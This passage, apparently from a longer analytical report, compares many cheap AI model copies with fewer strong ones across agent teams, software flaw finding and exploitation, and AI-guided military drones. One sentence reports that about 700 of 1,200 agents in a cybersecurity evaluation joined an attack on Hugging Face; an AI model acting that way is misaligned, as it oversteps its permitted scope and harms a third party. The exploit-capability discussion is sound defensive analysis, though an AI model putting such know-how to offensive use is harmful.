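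On short exam questions, teamwork looks somewhat better. Wunderlich and colleagues gave the 70B Llama model up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.7% with voting, to 70.0% with debate and to 71.4% when copies combined their proposals. Mirzaei found no such advantage over voting, but his models were much smaller. In Wunderlich's tests, the extra compute raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hardest questions and by only about two points on the easy ones. A side that can tell which questions are hard would do better to concentrate its copies there.

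### Strong planners with cheap workers

Anthropic's team suggests a compromise for a side with only a little access to the best model, which is to have it plan and let cheap copies do the rest. But Anthropic reported no results for a team made up entirely of Opus or entirely of Sonnet, so its test can't show whether the mixture was a good use of money. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried such teams directly on 100 web research tasks. Their results for centralised teams were:

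| Strong and weak model | Strong coordinator, weak workers | Weak coordinator, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

In all three families, the strong coordinator with weak workers did worst. Worker quality seems to have mattered more than planner quality, although differences of a few points could be chance. The Claude comparison is the least certain, because a chart in the same paper puts the all-strong team at 32% instead of 43%. The pattern fits Wunderlich and colleagues' finding that a large model couldn't recover good reasoning from a small model's proposals. A planner can divide up the search, but if a worker misses the relevant page, the planner may never get any information about it.

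Decentralised teams coped better with weak members. One GPT-5 and two GPT-5-nano agents scored 51%, about the same as the 50% scored by three GPT-5 agents. One Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Gemini 2.0 Flash agents scored 37%, compared with 43% for an all-strong team. The researchers attribute most of the success of these mixed teams to the stronger member. A group that votes after a debate can adopt a good answer that one member found, but a coordinator that does no searching itself must rely on its workers' reports.

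Anthropic may have gotten a better result with cheap workers because Sonnet 4 was a capable model in its own right, probably much closer to Opus 4 than GPT-5-nano was to GPT-5. The team of agents could also use more tokens than the single agent. Cheap workers are most useful when they can do each part of the job and need help only with the planning.

### A compiler built by sixteen agents

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported a much larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for $20,000, or about $10 per session. The compiler could build Linux 6.9, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor.

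A compiler is close to ideal for checking and retrying stages, because programmers can test it by compiling existing programs and seeing whether they run, and different agents can work on different failures. *Link* (2026), a blog summary of the project, describes the tests, feedback and other scaffolding that Carlini had to design so that the agents could work on shared code without him. According to the summary, the compiler also handled the database programs SQLite and Postgres, but had limitations he couldn't fix. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review was that design becomes more important as AI automates coding.

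Carlini reports no result for a single agent with the same budget, so we can't tell how much the team of 16 contributed. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) does report that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large sets of tests. Even on a task so well suited to parallel work and automatic checking, the agents had to be good enough before running more of them was worth the money.

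## Finding and fixing software flaws: evidence from cyber defence

In software security, attackers and defenders search the same code for the same flaws, so researchers can count what each model finds. The work has four stages. Finding means spotting code that may be unsafe. Triage means working out which reported flaws are real and how serious they are. Patching means fixing the code and getting the fix to users. Exploitation means turning a flaw into a working attack, which attackers need to do and defenders mostly don't. Extra copies of a model help much more at some stages than at others.

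### When an attacker needs only one flaw

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker finds each one with probability 0.5. The defender finds and fixes each one first with probability 0.9, independently of the attacker. Any given flaw then has a 5% chance of being one that the attacker finds and the defender has missed. With *n* flaws, an attacker who finds each with probability *a* and a defender who fixes each with probability *d*:

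chance of at least one open flaw for the attacker = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ⁿ

The defender fixes 90 of the 100 flaws on average, but the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw 99.4% of the time. If the defender fixes each flaw with probability 0.99, the attacker's chance falls to about 39%, and at 0.999 it falls to about 5%.

A defender can find more flaws by running extra copies of a model. If a weak model has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw on each pass through the code, and the passes are independent, then 10 passes find about 90% of the flaws, 21 find 99% and 31 find 99.9%. Tripling the compute therefore takes the defender from near-certain failure to a small risk of failure. Extra copies then help the attacker less, because even an attacker who finds every flaw succeeds only 63% of the time against a defender who fixes 99% of them.

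Now suppose that the attacker's model can find ten of the flaws that the defender's model can't. Even if the defender ran enough copies to fix all of the other 90, the attacker would still find at least one of the ten more than 99.9% of the time. If neither model can find those ten, and the defender fixes 99% of the rest, the attacker has about a 36% chance of finding an unfixed flaw. A defender can therefore manage with a mediocre model as long as the attacker's is no better.

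An attack often needs more than one flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. If the attacker in the example needs any two open flaws, the 39% risk falls to 9%. But with ten flaws that only the attacker's model can find, the attacker still gets at least two 98.9% of the time.

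### How the balance shifts as both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a race to find zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has *N* flaws, the attacker puts in *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, and each unit finds one flaw on average until none are left. Then:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

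If software has 100 flaws and each side puts 10 units of effort into finding them, the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days. With 50 units each, the number rises to 25, but it falls back to 9 with 90 units each and to zero with 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker can find few that the defender hasn't already fixed.

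In this model, a large advantage in compute helps whichever side has it. If the defender always puts in ten times the attacker's effort, the attacker can expect at most 2.5 zero-days, and gets none once the defender reaches 100 units of effort. If the attacker has the tenfold advantage, it can expect 90 zero-days by the time the defender has found ten flaws.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance, nobody adds new flaws to the code during the search, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern holds if the discoveries overlap more or if effort has diminishing returns. More overlap favours the defender, and they thought that discoveries made by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those made by people. Shared errors make majority voting among AI models less reliable, but if two models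 also tend to find the same flaws, a defender who runs one will fix many of the flaws an attacker would find with the other.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also requires a defender who can eventually find every flaw. If the defender's model cannot find ten of the 100 flaws, an attacker with a better model and enough effort keeps ten zero-days, no matter how many copies of its model the defender adds.

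Which side has the better model depends partly on compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that progress in chips and algorithms lets more people train a model of a given standard and lets those who already spend heavily train a better one. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones such as exploiting software flaws, and others reach them later. In the meantime, the leaders can use their models to protect software against weaker models. Pilz and colleagues add that if models stop improving much, those with large amounts of compute may still be able to defend by running more copies or faster ones.

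They also list reasons why this protection might fail. Developers may not notice a dangerous capability before they release a model, and if someone steals or publishes the weights, the leader loses its head start at once. Some fields may favour attackers so strongly that neither a better model nor more copies would be enough.

### Small models on the flaws that Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the flaws it found, two of which became test cases for other models. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing software and could give an attacker complete control of a machine. The other, a subtler 27-year-old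 flaw, was in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, and could let an attacker crash machines remotely.

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, soon tested small and cheap models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported giving eight models the function that contained each flaw, along with some context and, for OpenBSD, a hint about what to consider. The models couldn't run any code. All eight identified the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only gpt-oss-120b produced the full chain of reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 produced part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

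A third test used a short program that looks unsafe but isn't. Gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer, while gpt-oss-120b and many larger models got it wrong. The program came from a well-known public exercise, and Fort first ran the test in May 2025, so some newer models now pass. Still, the models' ranking changed completely from one test to the next, so a defender looking for unknown flaws can't be sure which model is best.

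Fort concludes that a defender should use cheap models to scan everything. He writes that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. If a strong model recognises 90% of the flaws in the code it examines, but the budget covers a tenth of the code, it would find about 9 of every 100 flaws. Small models that recognise 30% but examine all the code would find 30. They would also raise false alarms across ten times as much code, and may miss the same difficult flaws on every pass.

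A strong model can also be run many times. Anthropic had Mythos rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then ran many copies in parallel on different files, starting with the most promising. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A large company or a government can afford to run the whole search, even if a small volunteer project can't.

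Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) challenged AISLE's evidence by leaving out the hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability, eight times per model. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.6-plus. None gave a completely correct answer for either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, identifying the right function and part of the explanation in two of its eight runs.

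The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini then recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen did so in seven of eight runs. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard, as Opus and Qwen each explained it fully in only one of eight runs and Gemini missed it every time. Choosing which function to examine is therefore a large part of the work, and Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on the models' performance in a fully automatic search.

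Semgrep's test is weaker evidence of what a great many copies could do. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 attempts has about a two-thirds chance of missing it in eight attempts, but would almost certainly find it in a hundred. Semgrep notes that running a model ten times makes financial sense if it costs a tenth as much. Its results also support using several models. When given whole files, Opus named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs and the right OpenBSD one in none, while Qwen named the OpenBSD one in all eight and the FreeBSD one only once. Most of these correct answers were listed after a mistaken one, but a defender who checked every suggestion from both models would have looked at the right function in both files.

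AISLE then tried a search without hand-picked code, described in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner ran cheap models in parallel over the whole core of FreeBSD and OpenBSD. It detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a model of 3.6 billion active parameters, and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In OpenBSD it found only unconfirmed candidates, and AISLE did not report finding the 27-year-old flaw. In an independent test by clearbluejar, *System Over Model, Tested*, two open-weight models searched about 50 files with the same scanner. They at first seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw, but a second run made that result less clear.

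Tools may matter as much as the number of attempts. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc, another security company, ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside an open-source coding agent. Opus reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus had missed that flaw all eight times.

The security researcher LiveOverflow compared small and large models on previously unknown software flaws. He reported that small models could find the same flaws as large ones if he ran them several times, and he recommends them for all but the most complex software. This supports the case for many small models, but he did not measure how many false alarms the extra runs produced.

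The companies in this dispute have commercial interests in it. Anthropic sells the model, AISLE sells a rival system built around cheaper models, and Semgrep concluded that models work best after the kind of automatic filtering it sells. AISLE announced in October 2026 that it was joining Cohere, a company that develops its own models.

### Results on real software

Tests on known flaws can't show how much a model would find when nobody knows the answer. The table includes searches of that kind, along with tests of exploitation. The Firefox discoveries come from Mozilla and Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* (2026). The results for open-source projects and for exploits against Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web programs, come from Carlini and colleagues. ExploitBench is a benchmark of exploits against V8, Google Chrome's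 JavaScript engine.

| Software | Work measured | Other system | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Security flaws found | 22 (Opus 4.6) | 271 |
| curl | Security flaws found | 6 (AISLE's system) | 1 |
| About 1,000 open-source projects | Crashes at the two lowest severity levels | about 250 to 275 (Opus 4.6) | 595 |
| The same projects | Complete control of the program | 0 (Opus 4.6) | 10 |
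| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Working exploits | 2 (Opus 4.6) | 181 |
| V8, on ExploitBench | Flaws exploited at the highest level, out of 41 | 1 to 2 (GPT-5.5) | 16 to 18 |

The Firefox figures are weaker evidence for model quality than they appear, because the search method changed along with the model. Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files early in 2026. Mozilla then built its own scaffold, which ran many copies of the model in parallel on separate virtual machines, each looking for flaws in one file. Mozilla credits its results both to better models and to better ways of steering them, running them at scale and filtering their reports. With the new scaffold, Opus 4.6 found many more flaws before Mozilla switched to Mythos.

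Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026. It credited 271 of them to Mythos in the Firefox 150 announcement, and outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models in the same scaffold, and a third by other methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of random input. That makes roughly 308 flaws from Mythos and 37 from other models. Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model had, so part of the difference may be due to compute. But other models had already searched Firefox in the preceding months, so Mythos most likely found many flaws they had missed.

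The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests the opposite. According to AISLE, Mythos reported five issues there, but only one was a real security flaw, and its severity was low. After the project fixed it, AISLE's system found six more in the corrected code. AISLE says it uses models that are widely available or derived from open models, so a good scaffold seems to have made up for a weaker model.

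It isn't clear how comparable the two searches of curl were. Critics point out that AISLE had been scanning curl since 2025, whereas Mythos scanned it once. Fort replies that AISLE's system also scanned the corrected version only once, and that both systems ran many analyses in parallel. Without figures for the compute each side used, the result is better evidence for scaffolds than for using many small models. Curl is also much smaller than a browser, and people and AI tools had already checked it unusually thoroughly, so Mythos had less to find. On FreeBSD, AISLE counts three flaws each for itself and Mythos, but one of the Mythos flaws is from just outside the period being compared.

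Many copies of a cheap, small model can match a better model at finding flaws that small models can recognise. The larger number of flaws found in Firefox suggests that a complex program still contains many that only a better model finds in practice.

### Telling real flaws from false alarms

A model that reports a flaw everywhere will never miss one, so Fort's first tests could not show whether the small models were good at triage. After publication, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran seven models on the original and corrected versions, usually three times each. They flagged the original every time but also raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs on the corrected code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run on both versions.

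Running more copies would not have fixed this. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in all three runs on the corrected code, so a vote among copies of any one of them would have given the same wrong answer. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code, which looks less like faulty code than a corrected function does. But a large program has far more safe functions than unsafe ones, so even a low rate can produce many more false alarms than real findings.

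Running the code is a much better way to check a suspected flaw than asking for another opinion. Mozilla tried having GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 read its code for flaws, but gave up on scaling the method because of false alarms. Its newer scaffold has the model write a test to trigger the suspected fault, then runs the test. For memory errors, a common and dangerous type of flaw, a standard tool detects the fault as the program runs. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real.

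With a verifier that good, false alarms waste only compute, so a defender can use a weak model that produces many of them. Carlini and colleagues focused mainly on memory errors, partly because these are so easy to verify. When only a person can confirm a flaw, each false report takes up a maintainer's time. Semgrep notes that automatic confirmation can also miss flaws, because a defender who keeps only those for which a model can build a working exploit will discard real flaws that the model couldn't exploit.

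Judging severity also takes people. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before they went to software maintainers. The contractors' severity ratings matched Mythos's exactly in 89% of 198 cases and were within one level in 98%. Mythos's ratings are therefore good enough to help decide which flaws to fix first, and Anthropic said the volume of reports might eventually force it to relax its human review. Triage has thus depended less on the number or quality of models than on whether an easy test exists.

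### Turning flaws into attacks

Mythos's lead was much larger in exploitation. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, which succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. If the two models made about the same number of attempts, Opus would need roughly 90 times as many attempts as Mythos to produce the same number of working exploits.

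Even that estimate assumes that Opus fails by chance. Its two successes may have come from one unusually easy flaw, in which case further attempts would mostly repeat them. The exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other protections.

The tests on open-source projects show the same difference within one experiment. Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside input, and graded the worst crash on five levels. Mythos caused a little over twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6, a gap that a few more runs of Opus might close. At the highest level, complete control of the program, Mythos succeeded on ten targets and Opus on none. These are Anthropic's figures for its own products, but ExploitBench results show a similar gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5, a model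 from another developer. Mythos cost much more to run on that benchmark, so the comparison was not at equal compute. Mythos and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the simulated company network described earlier, which suggests that the gap is specific to building new exploits.

AISLE's tests can't contradict this, because the small models only described how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their general plans were plausible, but none proposed Mythos's solution to the main practical difficulty, though several suggested untested alternatives. Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models, but argues that defenders rarely need to exploit flaws. Mozilla, for example, generally doesn't build exploits and treats any serious memory error as dangerous.

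Model quality has therefore mattered much more than the number of copies in exploiting software flaws so far. This is a problem for a defender with many weak copies, because an attacker needs only a few successes. Attackers can also use many copies. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but there was no comparison to separate the effect of the agents' number from that of their quality.

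### Patching and the defender's other advantages

Defenders have several advantages that don't depend on the number or quality of their models. One is access to source code, the human-readable form of a program. A company that keeps its source code private can search it for flaws directly, while attackers must work from the finished product. When the security company XBOW tested models on finding flaws in websites, Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 was largest when both had to work from the source code alone. A defender with private code and a strong model may therefore gain more from that model than an attacker would. Open-source projects lack this advantage because anyone can read their code.

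Defenders can also change the program. One patch removes a flaw for every user who installs it, however many copies of a model the attacker runs. A design change can remove many flaws at once. Mozilla changed part of Firefox after outside researchers found several ways through the same weak point. It later found in its logs many attempts by AI models to use that route, which the new design had blocked. Defenders don't have to find each flaw before making this kind of change, so it can protect even against flaws their model can't find.

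Early access gives defenders a temporary lead in quality. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of companies and open-source developers access to Mythos before any wider release. According to Fort, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. While the arrangement lasts, and if no attacker has a comparable model, only the defenders can find the flaws that require the best model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzing tools, but warn that the transition could be turbulent.

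Compute limits this advantage too. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. A developer with the best model but too few chips can protect only some of the software that needs it. The advantage also lasts only until rivals catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders might have.

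During that time they have to patch the flaws they find, which takes much longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before passing them on, to avoid swamping maintainers.

A well-staffed organisation can greatly increase the number of flaws it fixes. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes, sorted reports and managed the releases. Better models write clearer reports and can suggest patches, but Mozilla found that every flaw still needed careful attention from its staff. A project with two volunteers would fall behind with far fewer reports, and running more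 copies of a flaw-finding model would only add to its backlog of unfixed flaws.

In the model of 100 flaws, the defender's 0.99 has to be the probability that a flaw is found and fixed and that users have installed the fix, since the flaw stays open until then. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws but patches only 90% of those in time, the attacker's chance of finding an open one rises from 39% back to 99.6%. Mozilla ordinarily keeps the details of security flaws private for several months after releasing a fix, because some users are slow to update. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could also build exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched.

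## Numbers against quality in military force

A military force, like a team defending software, can spend its budget on many cheap units or on fewer good ones. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a smaller force's units must be to match a larger force. His answer depends on how the two sides fight. It applies somewhat to drones but very little to copies of a model in a data centre.

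### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose every unit can fire on every enemy unit. Side A has *A* units left, each of which destroys *a* enemy units an hour, and side B has *B* units left, each of which destroys *b*. The two sides then lose units at these rates:

dA/dt = −b × B and dB/dt = −a × A

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives a × A × dA = b × B × dB. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the sides have *A₀* and *B₀* units, gives:

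a × (A₀² − A²) = b × (B₀² − B²)

Under the square law, a force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number. If forces A and B fight to the end, A wins when a × A₀² is greater than b × B₀², where a and b are the quality of each side's units and A₀ and B₀ are their starting numbers. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

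Now suppose that units fight one against one, and spare units wait their turn. With *D* duels under way, A loses b × D units an hour and B loses a × D. Dividing one rate by the other removes *D*, and the result is the linear law:

a × (A₀ − A) = b × (B₀ − B)

In this case, a force's strength is its quality times its numbers. The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more targets.

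If 1,000 cheap drones fight 250 better ones, each better drone has to be 16 times as effective to match them under the square law, because 1,000 squared is 16 times 250 squared. Under the linear law, it has to be only 4 times as effective. Effectiveness includes survival, so a drone that destroys enemies four times as fast and is four times as hard to destroy counts as 16 times as effective. If all the drones were equally good, the larger force would lose about 32 drones destroying the smaller one under the square law, and 250 under the linear law.

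Both laws assume that the units within each side are identical, that their effectiveness stays constant, and that neither side retreats or receives reinforcements. The square law also assumes that every unit is in range, can see the enemy, and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last one. A force that loses sight of its enemy may therefore lose much of the benefit of its numbers.

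### What historical battles show

Both laws make a side's losses depend on the size of its opponent, as Fain (1977) explains in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, so researchers can test them against records of real battles. The laws have done badly in these tests. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reanalysed the German offensive of 1944–45 using data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither law fitted. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the Dupuy Institute counted nine tests on datasets it had compiled, including eight that other researchers had run without its knowledge. None established the square law, and in the institute's view none really established the linear law either. *Combat Models and Historical Data* found some support for simple models of this kind in the US Civil War, but also problems with them.

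Researchers have tried to improve the fit by adding detail. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) counts tanks lost to artillery as well as to other tanks. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) adds variables for tactics and timing. But a model adjusted to fit one campaign may predict the next one badly. The factors of 4 and 16 show how much the form of combat could matter, but they are a poor guide to how many drones to buy.

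### Why copies in a data centre are different

The square law comes from attrition, and copies of a model in a data centre don't suffer attrition. An enemy could bomb the building or cut its power, but that would stop all the copies there at once. Running more copies therefore doesn't protect the others, so ten times as many copies can do at most ten times as much work.

Their work also has no effect on a battle until sensors have found a target, a weapon is within range and an order has reached whoever will fire it. Suppose an army's copies of a model can examine 50,000 images a day, its drones supply 10,000, the images show 300 targets, and the army has 100 missiles. Ten times as many copies would add no strikes, though a better model might choose the 100 most valuable targets. If the drones supplied 500,000 images, extra copies would help find better targets, but the army would still have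 only 100 missiles.

The value of compute therefore depends on where the model runs and what else is scarce there. The limits are different on board a drone or missile, at a field headquarters, and in a data centre for planning and intelligence.

### Models on drones and missiles

A drone has to carry its computer and run it on a battery. It can't rely on a large model elsewhere, because jamming may cut its radio link at any time. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips. A module with the chip, the software and sometimes a camera is usually smaller than a bar of soap. A country with more data-centre chips can train and test such models faster, but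 those chips don't let it fit a larger one on the drone.

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. They mainly attack vehicles, positions and people. Most fly only once, so the expected number of hits is the number launched times the hit rate. This gives numbers and quality equal weight, as the linear law does.

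CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. In War on the Rocks, a drone operator reported from his own records that 43% of his team's sorties hit their target, or 20–30% if he included missions the team had declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming. He did not compare drones with and without AI guidance. From a baseline of 43%, a rise to 70–80% would less than double the number of hits. The two sources also define success differently. The operator counted a hit only if the drone struck the right target and exploded, whereas CSIS says that Ukrainian forces expect autonomous drones to strike within a "reasonable radius".

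Even if a small module only doubled a drone's effectiveness, it would achieve as much as launching two drones instead of one. It would also reduce the number of soldiers needed. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) describes drones as Ukraine's answer to both Russian artillery and its own shortage of soldiers. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

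Few drones had such guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, and predicted a twelvefold increase in killing power. This prediction seems too high, because if the number of drones stayed the same and half of them became three to four times as likely to hit, hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

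Successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, which gives no totals. The ministry also tested drones from seven companies, which had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing, so a pass is only weak evidence that a product is reliable. The ministry's account doesn't mention jamming.

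Autonomous guidance also lets cheap drones search for targets farther away. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI guide them to the military targets they find. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, and expected that operators would still be needed.

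### Losses and countermeasures

The scale of the drone war is clearer than its results. Horowitz and Schwartz's *Stealth and Scale* (2024) cites a report that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. That is probably too low for 2024, when Ukraine built more than 160,000 a month, mostly single-use types. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 soldiers. These figures are hard to verify, but if they are right, most hits caused no casualties. Russian drones also do much of the damage on the Ukrainian side. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* cites a Ukrainian expert who attributed 70% of injuries near Pokrovsk in 2025 to FPV attacks along roads, based on data from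 one unnamed medical facility.

Neither side's hit rate stays fixed for long. According to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, the effectiveness of one of Ukraine's main long-range drones may have begun to recover in 2026 after a long, steep decline. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers have added fibre-optic cables to cheap drones. The pilot's commands travel through the cable instead of by radio, so the enemy can't jam them, even if the drone's model is no better. A side that has ten times as many drones but adapts slowly could lose its advantage within months.

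### Compute at a field headquarters

A headquarters near the front can run larger models than a drone can, but soldiers have to move, power and hide the hardware. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer distinguishes this "edge" compute from compute in commercial data centres. He expects many military systems to use models in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a large national stock of chips helps those systems. Ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their connection to these data centres, so they need models that run on their own equipment.

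DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs at least five of Nvidia's GB200 chips to hold its weights, so a headquarters that could power only four would have to use a smaller model, even if its country owned millions of chips. Running more copies of the smaller model would still help staff with many separate reports to process.

Dotterrer estimates that frontier capabilities take up to twelve months to reach consumer hardware. An army limited to such hardware would be about a year behind the best models, and so would an enemy with the same limits. Any advantage would depend largely on which side adapted new models to its equipment faster. The US Department of Defense has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Dotterrer warns that meeting this deadline requires suitable hardware and engineers who understand military problems, and that officers in the army's own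 programme for training such engineers are less likely to be promoted than the rest of the force.

### Intelligence and planning

Analysts far from the front can use models of any size, and they have plenty of work for them. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines information from many sources on a shared map, takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day, according to CSIS. AI helps decide which live drone videos people should watch first. More chips would be useful immediately, because automated analysis takes so much computing power that the team behind the video system saves its later, more detailed analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage and leaves clearer footage to people.

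The same project also gives some support to using many small models. The defence ministry's Avengers team found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, analysed drone video much more accurately than a single comprehensive model. The small models' advantage came from specialisation, so many copies of one small model would not have had the same effect.

Cheap sensors and expensive ones can work together. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound and usually reports them within 12 seconds. Each station costs about $500, and the network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres. Ukrainian forces can keep many radars switched off, hiding them from attackers, until Zvook detects something.

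Ukraine uses a tool called Griselda to extract intelligence from the text of group chats and intercepted Russian communications. CSIS describes methods for such work that pick out names and sort messages by topic, and these don't necessarily require a large language model. CSIS says AI replaces 99% of the human labour in analysing sound and text. If people still have to do the remaining 1%, the same staff could process up to 100 times as much material. Beyond that, running more copies of the AI would add nothing unless they also reduced the human share.

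Planning and targeting depend more on people. The Pentagon's 30-day rule shows that it wants its staff to have the latest commercial models, but access alone doesn't show that their plans improve. Extra copies of a model mostly give commanders more plans to judge. In Ukraine, people still decide whether to strike. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* makes a similar point about shooting down drones, where each operator can handle only so many targets a minute. An operator can handle more if they only have to choose the target and approve the attack while software steers the interceptor. Here, a model good enough to take over part of the job raises output more than extra copies that depend on the same operator.

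### The case for precise mass

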